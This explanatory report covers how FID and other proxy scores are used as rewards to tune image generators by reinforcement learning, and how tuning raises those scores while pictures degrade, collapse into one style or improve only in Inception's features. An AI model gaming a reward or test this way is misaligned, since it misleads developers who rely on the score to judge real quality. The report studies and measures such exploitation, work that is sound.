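# Reward hacking of FID and other proxy quality scores when image generators are tuned by reinforcement learning

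## How a score is used to tune an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a text prompt or a category label such as "goldfish". Developers first pretrain the network on a large collection of existing pictures so that its output resembles them. They then tune this pretrained network, or *base model*, toward a more specific goal, such as pictures that people like better or that follow the prompt more closely. Tuning often uses reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for them and shifts toward those with higher rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) explains that this tuning is needed because pretraining approximately maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real pictures, and likelihood is a poor guide to how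 good a picture looks.

The reward must be something a computer can calculate, and nobody has a formula for picture quality. Developers therefore optimize a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the quality and variety they want, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard benchmark for image generators, or the output of a network trained on human preferences. Tuning often raises the proxy reward while the pictures become distorted, uniform or no better, which is called *reward hacking*.

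### From noise to picture

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, x_T, and removes noise step by step, producing slightly cleaner versions x_{T−1}, x_{T−2} and so on until it reaches the finished picture, x₀. To train it, developers add random noise little by little to real pictures and fit the network to undo the corruption. The usual samplers draw each new version at random from a bell curve. The network computes the curve's centre from the previous version, and a preset schedule sets its width.

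*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes flow-matching models as the dominant type in image generation. These models also turn noise into a picture, but along a straighter path. Trainers blend a picture x₀ with noise x₁ in proportions set by a time t, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and fit the network to predict the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model that Liu and colleagues tuned, takes 40 steps by default.

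Token-based generators fill in a grid of discrete codes, or tokens, which stand for small regions of a picture. An encoder turns pictures into such grids, and a decoder converts a completed grid to pixels. An autoregressive model picks the tokens one at a time, each conditional on those already chosen, much as a language model picks words. A masked model starts with an empty grid and fills in several positions per pass.

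### Generation as a sequence of decisions

All these procedures build a picture through many small choices, which is the form reinforcement learning requires. In Black and colleagues' formulation for diffusion, the *state* at step t is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The *action* is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The *policy* is the probability distribution the sampler draws the action from, so tuning the generator means changing the policy. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the finished picture. For a token-based generator, the state is the prompt plus the tokens filled in so far, the action is the next token or batch of tokens, and the reward again comes at the end.

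The learning rule requires the probability of an output under the current model. That probability is intractable for a whole picture from a diffusion model, but it is easy to compute for a single step, because each step is a draw from a known normal distribution. The rule therefore works on individual steps, making those that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. It uses only the value of the score, not its derivative, so almost anything can serve as a reward. For example, Black and colleagues tuned one model to produce pictures with small JPEG files.

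When a score is differentiable, developers can also send its gradient back through the generator. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this with the distance that underlies FID. Several of the key 2026 results on optimizing FID come from this kind of direct gradient descent rather than from reinforcement learning. The generator can exploit the same weaknesses in the score under either method, but the two methods update it differently.

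Flow models had to be modified before they could be tuned this way. Their sampler is deterministic, so the same initial noise always produces the same picture. This leaves no convenient step probabilities to adjust and little variation to learn from. Liu and colleagues replaced the deterministic path with a random one that adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the direction to compensate, which keeps the distribution of noisy pictures at every t the same as before. They also found that 10 steps were enough when collecting training samples, and kept the full 40 for final use. Using fewer steps sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward.

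### GRPO, the advantage and the KL penalty

The algorithm that Liu and colleagues adapted is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that have grown up around the image version since mid-2025. The loop, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, is short. For one prompt, generate a group of G pictures, score each of them, convert the scores to advantages, update the model, and repeat. The *advantage* of picture i with reward Rᵢ is

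Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

that is, how far the picture scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Take four pictures with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes pictures like the last two more probable and pictures like the first two less so.

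Rewards are compared only within the group, so the best of four poor pictures still gets a positive advantage. Dividing by the spread also removes the scale of the differences. Rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 yield the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards with much larger gaps, so a difference of a few thousandths in a flawed score can affect the update as much as a large and meaningful one. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every step of a picture's generation receives the same advantage, so the early steps that settle the layout get the same credit as the late ones that settle the texture.

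The full objective adds two restraints. GRPO maximizes the average, over pictures and steps, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ is the probability of a step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the picture. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move far based on one batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The *KL penalty* grows as the tuned model π moves away from a reference π_ref, normally the base model, and the coefficient β sets its strength.

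At each step in a flow model, the penalty is the squared difference between the directions that the tuned model and the reference predict for the same noisy picture, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise schedule. Token-based generators can use the same penalty as language models, which compares token probabilities instead of bell curves. For a language model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used β = 0.04 and groups of 64 outputs.

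Clipping limits each update but does little to prevent slow drift over thousands of them. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that when developers use each batch for only one update, ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. The KL penalty is then the only term in the objective that keeps the generator close to its starting point.

The penalty weight β sets how closely the tuned generator is held to the base model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the distribution that maximizes the penalized objective. In it, the probability of a picture x is proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(R̃(x)/β), where π_ref(x) is the picture's probability under the base model and R̃ is the proxy reward. Suppose the base model produces two pictures equally often and their proxy rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model produces the higher-scoring picture 2.7 times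 as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so if the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order, the model almost always produces the worse picture. A large β guards against this but, as He and colleagues stress, it also holds the generator close to a base model that is itself imperfect.

### Scores for a single picture

GRPO needs a score for each picture, and the simplest source is a rule. To teach a model to render text, Liu and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "a sign that says [text]" and ran text-recognition software on the resulting pictures. Their reward measures only the lettering. They count the character edits needed to turn the recognized text into the requested text, divide by the length of the requested text, and subtract the result from 1, with a minimum reward of zero. A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" scores 0.75.

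A *pretrained reward model* is meant to measure a picture's overall appeal. It is a network trained to predict human judgments of generated pictures, often choices between two pictures for the same prompt. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are well-known examples. The LAION aesthetics predictor, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used, is a small linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. It takes its input from CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions in a common space. A pretrained reward model stays fixed during tuning and scores pictures much faster than a person could, but it may be less accurate on pictures unlike those in its training data.

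### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID scores a whole set of pictures at once. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to evaluate generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. The usual measure at the time, the Inception Score, ran generated pictures through a classifier and was higher when each picture clearly belonged to some category and the set covered many categories. It did not compare generated pictures with real ones, and Heusel and colleagues designed FID to do that.

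The calculation begins with a *feature extractor*, a pretrained network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers. For FID this is Inception-v3, which yields 2,048 numbers per picture. The evaluator runs it on a set of real pictures and on a set of generated ones and summarizes each set by its average vector and by its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The *Fréchet distance* between the sets, in the form that Yang and colleagues give, is

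FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The vectors μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and the first term is the squared distance between them. The matrices Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariances of those features. Tr, the trace, sums a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ means a matrix square root. The second term is zero when the covariances match and grows as they diverge. When the features come from Inception-v3, the result is FID, and a lower score is better.

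With a single feature the formula shrinks to something one can check by hand. The covariances become the squared standard deviations σ_r² and σ_g², the matrix square root becomes the product σ_r σ_g, and the second term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_r σ_g, which is (σ_r − σ_g)². So

FD = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

If a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in generated ones, the distance is (1 − 0)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 1.25. The shift in the mean contributes 1 and the narrower spread contributes 0.25. A generator that produced the same picture every time would have a distance of at least 1, even if that picture's feature value equaled the real mean, because its standard deviation would be 0.

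The large sample FID needs is a practical difficulty. Evaluators typically generate about 50,000 pictures for one FID value, and Yang and colleagues explain that a reliable estimate of a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 pictures. FID also gives one number for the whole set, while GRPO needs one per picture, so using FID as a reward requires a way to derive a score for each picture. The formula compares only averages and covariances of one network's features, so it leaves out much of what people see.

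### Fidelity and diversity

The Inception Score and FID both respond to two separate properties. *Fidelity* means that each picture looks right on its own, and *diversity* means that the set is varied. A generator can have either without the other. For example, it may produce a hundred flawless portraits of the same face, or a hundred different faces with smeared eyes. Heusel and colleagues describe an extreme loss of diversity called mode collapse, in which a generator's output shrinks to a few prototypes that are each perfectly meaningful.

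A reward that scores each picture separately does not measure diversity. The average reward for a prompt is highest when every picture is the top-scoring one, so a perfect optimizer would repeat that picture every time. Something close to this happened when Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty. The quality measures stayed high, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied and PickScore was 0.1 points lower (23.31 against 23.41).

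### What counts as reward hacking

Nobody knows how to write down the true reward for a picture, because people judge anatomy, lighting, composition, fit to the prompt and much else, and they weigh these differently from one request to the next. Human ratings come closest, but they are slow and noisy, and a tuning run generates new groups of pictures at every update. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every practical reward as a compression of such complex aims into one number, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under their definition, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it equals the true reward up to scaling.

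A definition of reward hacking thus has to refer to a true reward that exists in principle and that no one can compute. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, supply one that uses the base model twice. The base model first settles what counts as a proxy: on the outputs that it produces, the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R must have a positive correlation. This excludes scores that were never reasonable to begin with. Someone who rewards a generator for blur and obtains blurred pictures has chosen a bad goal, and no hacking has taken place. The base model also sets the threshold. Write J(π, R) for the average reward R that a policy π collects. A policy optimized for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base model, and the proxy is *hackable* if this holds for an optimal policy:

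J(π, R) < J(π_base, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃)

He and colleagues apply the same inequality to image generators. The word "some" in it matters because both good and bad generators can maximize a score. For example, a text-recognition reward reaches its maximum of 1 both on a crisp photograph of a shop sign and on correct lettering over a smeared background, so it does not favour the good generators over the bad ones.

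The text-rendering experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the difference in practice. The table gives the proxy reward and four automatic quality scores that were not used in the tuning. The researchers measured those four scores on DrawBench, a separate and more varied set of prompts. Higher is better for all five.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text accuracy (proxy) | DeQA (image quality) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
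|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Tuned without KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Tuned with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, text accuracy rose by 34 points, but all four other scores fell below the base model's. With the penalty, the generator gained almost as much accuracy and kept nearly all of its quality. The four other scores are also proxies, and a sign-maker who cared only about legible lettering might consider the unpenalized model an improvement. Whether the true reward fell depends on how much weight general picture quality deserves, and most people would give it enough to call the result reward hacking.

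One run in the same series of experiments failed without reward hacking. The random sampler has a setting for how much noise it injects. Performance improved as the researchers raised this setting to 0.7 and stayed level up to 1.0, but well beyond that the images degraded until the text reward was zero and training collapsed. As in the hacked run, the output was worse than the base model's. The proxy reward was also worse, so the optimizer had not exploited it, and anyone watching the reward curve would have noticed the failure. The hacked run's curve, by contrast, looks like that of a successful run and ends slightly higher than the sound model's.

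Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a result about why closeness to the base model helps. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base model's outputs, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. The gain in true reward is then at least

(1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where χ² is another divergence from the base model, one that grows much faster than KL on outputs that the base model rarely produces. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 1. If the generator reached the same proxy gain by moving further, to a χ² of 25, the bound drops to −1.25 and the true reward may have fallen. The correlation vouches for the proxy only where the base model's own outputs lie. The authors tested the idea in traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, a small grid world and a chatbot, all outside image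 generation, and an image developer cannot measure r without access to the true reward. The bound explains the KL penalty's usefulness better than it sets β.

The formal definition fits image generation poorly in two ways. J is an average over individual outputs, so a collapse in diversity does not lower it, and the PickScore result counts as hacking only if the true reward depends on the whole set of pictures. The definition also requires a fall below the base model, but a developer who gets a higher score and no better pictures from a long tuning run has still been misled. This report therefore uses *reward hacking* more broadly, to mean any rise in the proxy reward that leaves true quality or diversity unchanged or worse.

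## Turning FID into a reward

FID scores a set of about 50,000 images with one number, but reinforcement learning requires a signal about which images to make more probable. If every image's reward is the negative FID of the whole set, the generator learns nothing, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and every advantage becomes zero. Comparing several sets of 50,000 would produce different rewards, but a single update would require generating hundreds of thousands of images, and good and bad images in the same set would still receive the same reward.

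Smaller sets take less compute, but they give a different and less stable FID. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured an untuned generator's FID as 14.54 with 5,000 pictures and 8.86 with 50,000. Yang and colleagues optimized FID by direct gradient descent, not reinforcement learning. When they took the statistics from only the current batch of 1,024 pictures, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

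Unlike a *per-image reward*, such as a text-recognition score, a *distribution-level reward* depends on a whole set of pictures. It therefore needs a large background population to keep the statistics stable and some way to isolate how a few new pictures change them.

### Early rewards for sets of pictures

The first image researchers to reward whole sets of pictures wanted more variety, not a better FID. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a reward for fairness and diversity that is calculated over each small training batch and shared by every picture in it. To reduce gender and age bias, *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that measures how well a set of generated pictures covers an unbiased reference set.

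One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets through the similarities between their feature vectors. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the generated set, plus the average similarity within the reference set, minus twice the average similarity across the two. It is zero when the sets match. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) uses the negative squared MMD as a reward on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Following Miao and colleagues, it rewards each picture by its marginal contribution, which is the group's score minus its score without that picture.

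A small example shows which pictures this rule rewards. Suppose that pictures come in two kinds, A and B, with similarity 1 within a kind and 0 across kinds, and that the reference set is half A and half B. A group of three A's and one B has a squared MMD of 0.125. Without the B it would be 0.5, so the B gets a reward of 0.375. Without one of the A's it would be about 0.056, so each A gets a reward of about −0.07. The A's are penalized because the group has too many of them, even if each is an excellent picture.

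### Replacing one percent of the set

Li, Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to FID. Their *subset-replace* method generates a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across the ImageNet categories. For each reward, it replaces 50 randomly chosen pictures with newly generated ones of the same categories. All 50 new pictures receive the same reward, which is the negative FID of the changed set measured against an equally large set of real pictures. The method then computes advantages from these rewards across the whole batch, keeps only the best quarter of the samples and updates the generator on those. Every 10 updates, it regenerates the reference set with the current model.

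The reward still covers 50 pictures at a time, so a bad picture among 49 helpful ones gets a positive advantage. The method relies on many random draws to average this out. Li and colleagues argue that the signal is stable because FID varied by only 0.28% within a step when they replaced 50 pictures, a spread of about 0.04 points at an FID of 14. But GRPO-style training divides by this spread, so a small spread does not show that the signal is reliable. That depends on how much of the spread comes from the new pictures rather than from the choice of which old ones to remove. They put the variation due to that choice at 0.14% and call it negligible, but they compare it with a variation of 4.67% over the whole of training, which includes the overall improvement in FID.

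They tested the method on SiT-XL/2, a flow-matching generator for ImageNet categories. After 450 updates, FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images and not used in the reward, fell from 230.39 to 164.88. A simpler variant, which only continued training on the highest-reward samples, reached an FID of 6.98 and a DINOv2 distance of 183.75 in 120 updates. The best run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. In their profiling, calculating FID took 8% of the time per step.

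Their ablations, in which they changed one setting at a time, favoured the following choices:

- Replacing 50 pictures worked better than replacing 100 or 200. A larger subset costs more and spreads one reward over more pictures.
- A reference set of 5,000 beat one of 2,500, but 7,500 did worse than either. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to instability. So irregular a pattern also suggests that single runs differ a good deal by chance.
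- Refreshing the reference set every 10 updates beat intervals of 5 and 20.
- Training on the best quarter of all samples beat training on all of them, and normalizing rewards across the batch beat normalizing within groups.
- Reinforcement learning added nothing to a model that had already gone through the simpler variant.

In the training record, the untuned model has an FID of 8.86 under the final evaluation settings, not 8.30. Most of the gain came in the first 50 updates, which brought FID down to 6.56. It then rose to 7.12, fell to 5.77 at update 450 and was 6.04 at update 500, so the published value of 5.77 is the lowest point on an uneven curve. Training used 50 denoising steps per picture to save time, while evaluation used 250. Measured with 50 steps and 5,000 pictures, as in training, FID was lowest at update 250 and got worse afterwards, even while the 250-step result improved.

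The choice of sampler matters more to anyone using the result. Reinforcement learning needs the random sampler described in the previous section, but developers often prefer the deterministic one because it is faster. Li and colleagues found that the gains almost disappeared when they sampled the tuned model deterministically.

Li and colleagues therefore moved the randomness out of the sampler. EDM2, another family of ImageNet generators, comes with snapshots of the network from different points in its training, and a weighted average of snapshots usually works better than any one of them. EDM2's developers chose the weights by grid search. Li and colleagues instead trained a small network to propose eight weights at random, built the merged generator, sampled it deterministically and scored it by subset-replace. FID improved from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model, EDM2-XS, and from 2.57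 to 2.52 for the next size, EDM2-S. With only eight numbers to adjust, the optimizer has few ways to exploit the score, but also little room to improve it. Li and colleagues report no DINOv2 distance for these models, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends beyond Inception's features.

### The baseline and classifier-free guidance

An FID of 8.30 is high for SiT-XL/2, which Yang and colleagues measured at 2.12. *Classifier-free guidance* probably explains the gap. This standard sampling technique runs the network twice at each step, once with the category label and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. At a guidance scale of 1.5, the sampler uses 1.5 times the labelled prediction minus 0.5 times the unlabelled one. A scale of 1 means no guidance, because the sampler uses the labelled prediction alone.

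The 8.30 baseline is almost certainly unguided, although Li and colleagues do not mention guidance. They list ADM, an older diffusion model, at 10.94. *SiT* (2024), the paper that introduced the generator, gives the same score for ADM without guidance and 3.94 for a guided version that also uses an upsampler. With a guidance scale of 1.5, *SiT* reports SiT-XL at 2.15 with the deterministic sampler and 2.06 with the random one. Yang and colleagues' 2.12 also comes from two network evaluations per step, a sign of guidance.

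Tuning still improves FID for unguided sampling, and it adds no computation when the model generates images. But the tuned model's FID of 5.77 without guidance is 2.7 times the untuned model's FID with guidance. Li and colleagues give no result for the tuned model with guidance, so their experiment doesn't show that subset-replace improves SiT as people normally use it. Tuning may have produced some of the same improvement that guidance would have added anyway.

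### Leaving one picture out

In March 2026, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, reported results both with and without guidance. They tuned LlamaGen, which generates ImageNet pictures token by token, and they scored each picture individually. The reward for picture j is

r_j = FID(without j) − FID(with j)

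The reward for picture j is positive if the set's FID would be worse without that picture. A single batch is too small for reliable statistics, so Baran and colleagues keep running averages of the features' means and squares over recent batches. They blend the current batch into these averages twice, once with picture j and once without it, and use the difference in FID as the reward.

They also simplify the distance by replacing the full covariance matrix with one standard deviation per feature, which ignores how features vary together. The formula then becomes the one-feature version from the previous section, summed over all 2,048 features. In a test with the features compressed to 128 numbers, the full matrix gave a final FID of 4.13 and took 550 milliseconds per update, while the simplified distance gave 4.30 and took 30 milliseconds. The simplified distance on all 2,048 features also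 took about 30 milliseconds and gave the best FID of the three, 3.83.

In the main experiments, the total reward is this leave-one-out FID plus two per-image rewards with equal weight. The per-image rewards are CLIPScore, which measures how well the picture matches its category name, and HPSv2. A KL penalty and a bonus for varied token choices restrain the updates. Each model trained for 600 updates. The guided columns in the table come from separate runs that used guidance during both tuning and evaluation.

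| LlamaGen model | FID without guidance, untuned | FID without guidance, tuned | FID with guidance, untuned | FID with guidance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (smallest) | 20.89 | 8.91 | 7.06 | 6.31 |
| L | 10.24 | 5.12 | 4.64 | 3.83 |
| XL (largest) | 12.66 | 4.55 | 3.96 | 3.82 |

For the largest LlamaGen model, tuning cut FID by 8.11 points without guidance and by 0.14 with it. Guidance already supplies most of what tuning adds to an unguided model. LlamaGen is a different kind of generator from SiT and its reward had other components, so these numbers do not carry over to SiT, but they are a reason to expect a much smaller gain there with guidance on. Tuning is also useful in practice because the tuned XL model without guidance comes close to the untuned one with guidance, at half the network evaluations.

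Human raters' choices followed a similar pattern. Baran and colleagues showed raters pairs of pictures from the tuned and untuned L models and asked which looked more realistic. Without guidance, they chose the tuned model 318 times and the untuned one 149 times, with 103 ties. With guidance, the count was 117 to 102, with 41 ties, a difference chance could easily produce.

Without the two per-image rewards or a KL penalty, the leave-one-out reward still lowered the guided L model's FID from 4.64 to 3.97, but the Inception Score fell from 196.78 to 188.08.

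### FIDgrad

In October 2026, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, replaced the subtraction with a derivative. Their reward, *FIDgrad*, measures how fast FID would start to fall if the generator produced a particular picture slightly more often. Formally, it mixes a tiny share ε of that picture into the current output and takes the negative derivative of FID at ε = 0:

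reward = −2(μ_g − μ_r)ᵀu − uᵀ(I − B)u + Tr[(I − B)Σ_g]

Here u is the picture's feature vector minus the generated mean μ_g, I is the identity matrix, and B is a matrix built from the real and generated covariances, which equals I when they match. The first term rewards a picture for pulling the generated mean toward the real one, and the other two reward it for bringing the generated spread closer to the real spread.

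With one feature, the derivation takes a few lines. The distance is (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)². Mixing in a share ε of a picture at distance u from the generated mean shifts that mean by εu and changes the variance by ε(u² − σ_g²). Differentiating and reversing the sign gives

reward = −2(μ_g − μ_r)u − (1 − σ_r/σ_g)(u² − σ_g²)

Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the generated feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the spread already matches, so the second term vanishes and the reward is −2u. If the generated feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the means match but the generated images vary too little, and the reward is u² − 0.25.

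| Distance u from the generated mean | Reward when the generated mean is 1 and the deviation 1 | Reward when the generated mean is 0 and the deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6 | 8.75 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −6 | 8.75 |

In the first case, a picture at u = −1 has a feature value of 0, exactly the average of real pictures, and gets a reward of 2. A picture at u = −3 has a value of −2, which is unusual among real pictures, but gets a reward of 6. The reward has no upper limit, so an extreme outlier on the correct side scores best. In the second case, outliers on both sides score well, and the most typical picture is the only one in the table with a negative reward.

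The reward thus reflects what the set lacks, not how good the picture is. The same picture, with a feature value of exactly 0, gets a reward of 2 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. Once the generated mean and deviation match the real ones, every picture gets 0, whether it is a sharp photograph or a smear. Until they match, a smear that moves the feature in the needed direction gets the same reward as a sharp photograph with the same feature value.

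Replacing a finite share of the set somewhat limits the benefit of outliers. In the first case, suppose the generator swaps 1% of the set for new pictures that all have the same feature value u, as in subset-replace. The distance falls furthest, from 1 to about 0.91, when u is about −6, which is still five standard deviations from the real average. At u = −20 the swap more than doubles the distance, because the outliers inflate the spread. FIDgrad has no such turning point because it is computed for an infinitely small share.

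FIDgrad's main protection is that the generated statistics change during training. The reward for moving the mean toward its target shrinks as the mean gets closer, and reverses if the mean overshoots. Erbach and colleagues update the statistics slowly, by 0.1% per training step, so old output takes about 700 steps to lose half its weight. They acknowledge that individual updates may not lower FID.

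Their experiment limited the optimizer's ability to produce outliers. The generator, MAR-B, fills an ImageNet picture patch by patch, and its weights stayed frozen. Reinforcement learning trained only a separate network that selects which patches to fill next. Each group of eight pictures shared the same category label and the same noise, so the pictures differed only because their patches were filled in a different order. An extended version lets the network delete patches and regenerate them after more of the picture has been filled in.

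Without deletions, learned ordering lowered FID to 2.78, from 4.09 with random ordering. To check for reward hacking, Erbach and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance with five feature extractors other than Inception. They divided each distance by that of real validation pictures, so that real pictures score 1, and averaged the five ratios. This held-out average fell by 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28, while FID fell by 32%, so most of the gain is specific to Inception's features.

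Deleting and regenerating 32 patches in random order, without any learning, gave a worse FID of 3.80 but a better held-out score of 12.82. The best combination, learned ordering with 32 learned deletions, reached an FID of 2.70 and a held-out score of 12.47. In each of three further training runs, learned deletions beat random ones on the held-out measure, by 0.19 on average, so the network learns something from the reward that also improves scores from other extractors. The improvement is small given that training used about 30% as much computation as pretraining MAR-B. All these results are unguided, and none of them shows how FIDgrad would affect a generator if it could change the generator's own weights.

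### Do distribution-level rewards resist collapse?

Li and colleagues argue that per-image rewards cause collapse because they push each picture independently toward the same high-scoring target. Repeating one picture shrinks the covariance of the generated features, which raises FID. A distribution-level reward therefore penalizes the loss of variety directly, whereas a KL penalty only keeps the generator close to the base model.

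Their SiT run is a fair test of the argument because they set the KL weight to zero. The model kept most of its variety. Coverage, the share of real pictures with a generated picture nearby in feature space, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Recall, how much of the range of real pictures the generator can reach, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.698 to 0.729. On their conference slide, Li and colleagues argue that the model did not overfit to FID because six other measures improved. Recall is not on the list, and two of the six, MMD and a related distance called KID, use the same Inception features as the reward. The DINOv2 result is better evidence against overfitting. They also compare their model with a SiT tuned on ImageReward, whose FID rose to 34.26, but FID naturally favours the model trained on it.

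This protection is limited because FID compares only the means and covariances of the features. In the example above, a generator that made only two pictures, with feature values −1 and 1, would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its distance from the real distribution would be 0. Matching the covariances of 2,048 features takes far more than two pictures, but not unlimited variety. On ImageNet, part of the spread comes from differences between categories, so a generator could lose variety within each category and keep much of the total spread.

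Baran and colleagues checked for this by comparing eight pictures per category with DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The guided L model scored 0.53 both before and after tuning. A version tuned with the same per-image rewards, but without the FID reward or the bonus for varied tokens, scored 0.49, and its FID was 6.37 instead of 3.83. The FID reward probably accounts for most of the FID gap, since FID was 6.21 in a run without that reward and 4.96 in a run without the bonus.

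In their tests with the FID reward alone, the KL penalty made almost no difference. FID was 4.07 with it and 3.97 without. When they trained on all three rewards and removed the penalty, FID rose to 10.14, more than twice the untuned model's 4.64, while the Inception Score climbed from 196.78 to 342.91. The FID reward was still part of the total, at the same weight, but it did not stop the two per-image rewards from moving the generator's output away from the distribution of real images. A developer who adds FID to a preference reward in this way still needs the KL penalty.

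## What FID does not measure

A reward based on FID can improve a generator only as far as FID tracks the quality and variety of its pictures. FID compares the averages and covariances of one network's features for real and generated pictures, estimated from a limited sample. The choice of network, the choice of statistics and the sample size each make the score differ from what people see, even before anyone optimizes it.

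### Features trained to sort ImageNet

The 2,048 features used for FID come from the second-to-last layer of Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A single linear step turns these features into category scores. Nothing in training pushed the features to capture details that don't help with this classification.

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a picture affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated pictures, added one more, and traced its influence on FID back to regions of that picture. They used portraits from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on the FFHQ collection of faces. The most influential regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the Inception network's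 strongest predictions for a portrait are objects such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps.

They then tested whether FID could fall without the pictures getting better. In the simplest test, they discarded generated pictures until the network's top predictions had the same distribution as for real pictures. For portraits, this meant the network predicted "seat belt" and "bow tie" as often for the generated set as for the real one. This lowered FID by about 10% on each of five datasets.

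A stronger version matched all the features at once. For most datasets, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated a pool of 250,000 pictures, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize the pool's weighted FID. They then sampled 50,000 pictures from the pool, allowing repeats, with the weights as probabilities. They did not change the generator, only which of its pictures were selected. The table shows how far FID fell, and how far the Fréchet distance fell when they recalculated it with two other feature extractors. One was ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and the other was CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet.

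| Dataset | FID, random pictures | FID, resampled | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −4% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −11% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −5% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −38% | −11% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −5% |

A real improvement of 60% would be obvious, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could not see one. They also compared pictures from the tenth of the pool with the largest weights to pictures from the tenth with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in about the same proportions, so the resampling had not simply removed the failures. They judged this by eye, without a rater study, and they allow that the pictures may have improved in some minor way. The small changes in the CLIP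 distance are consistent with a minor improvement.

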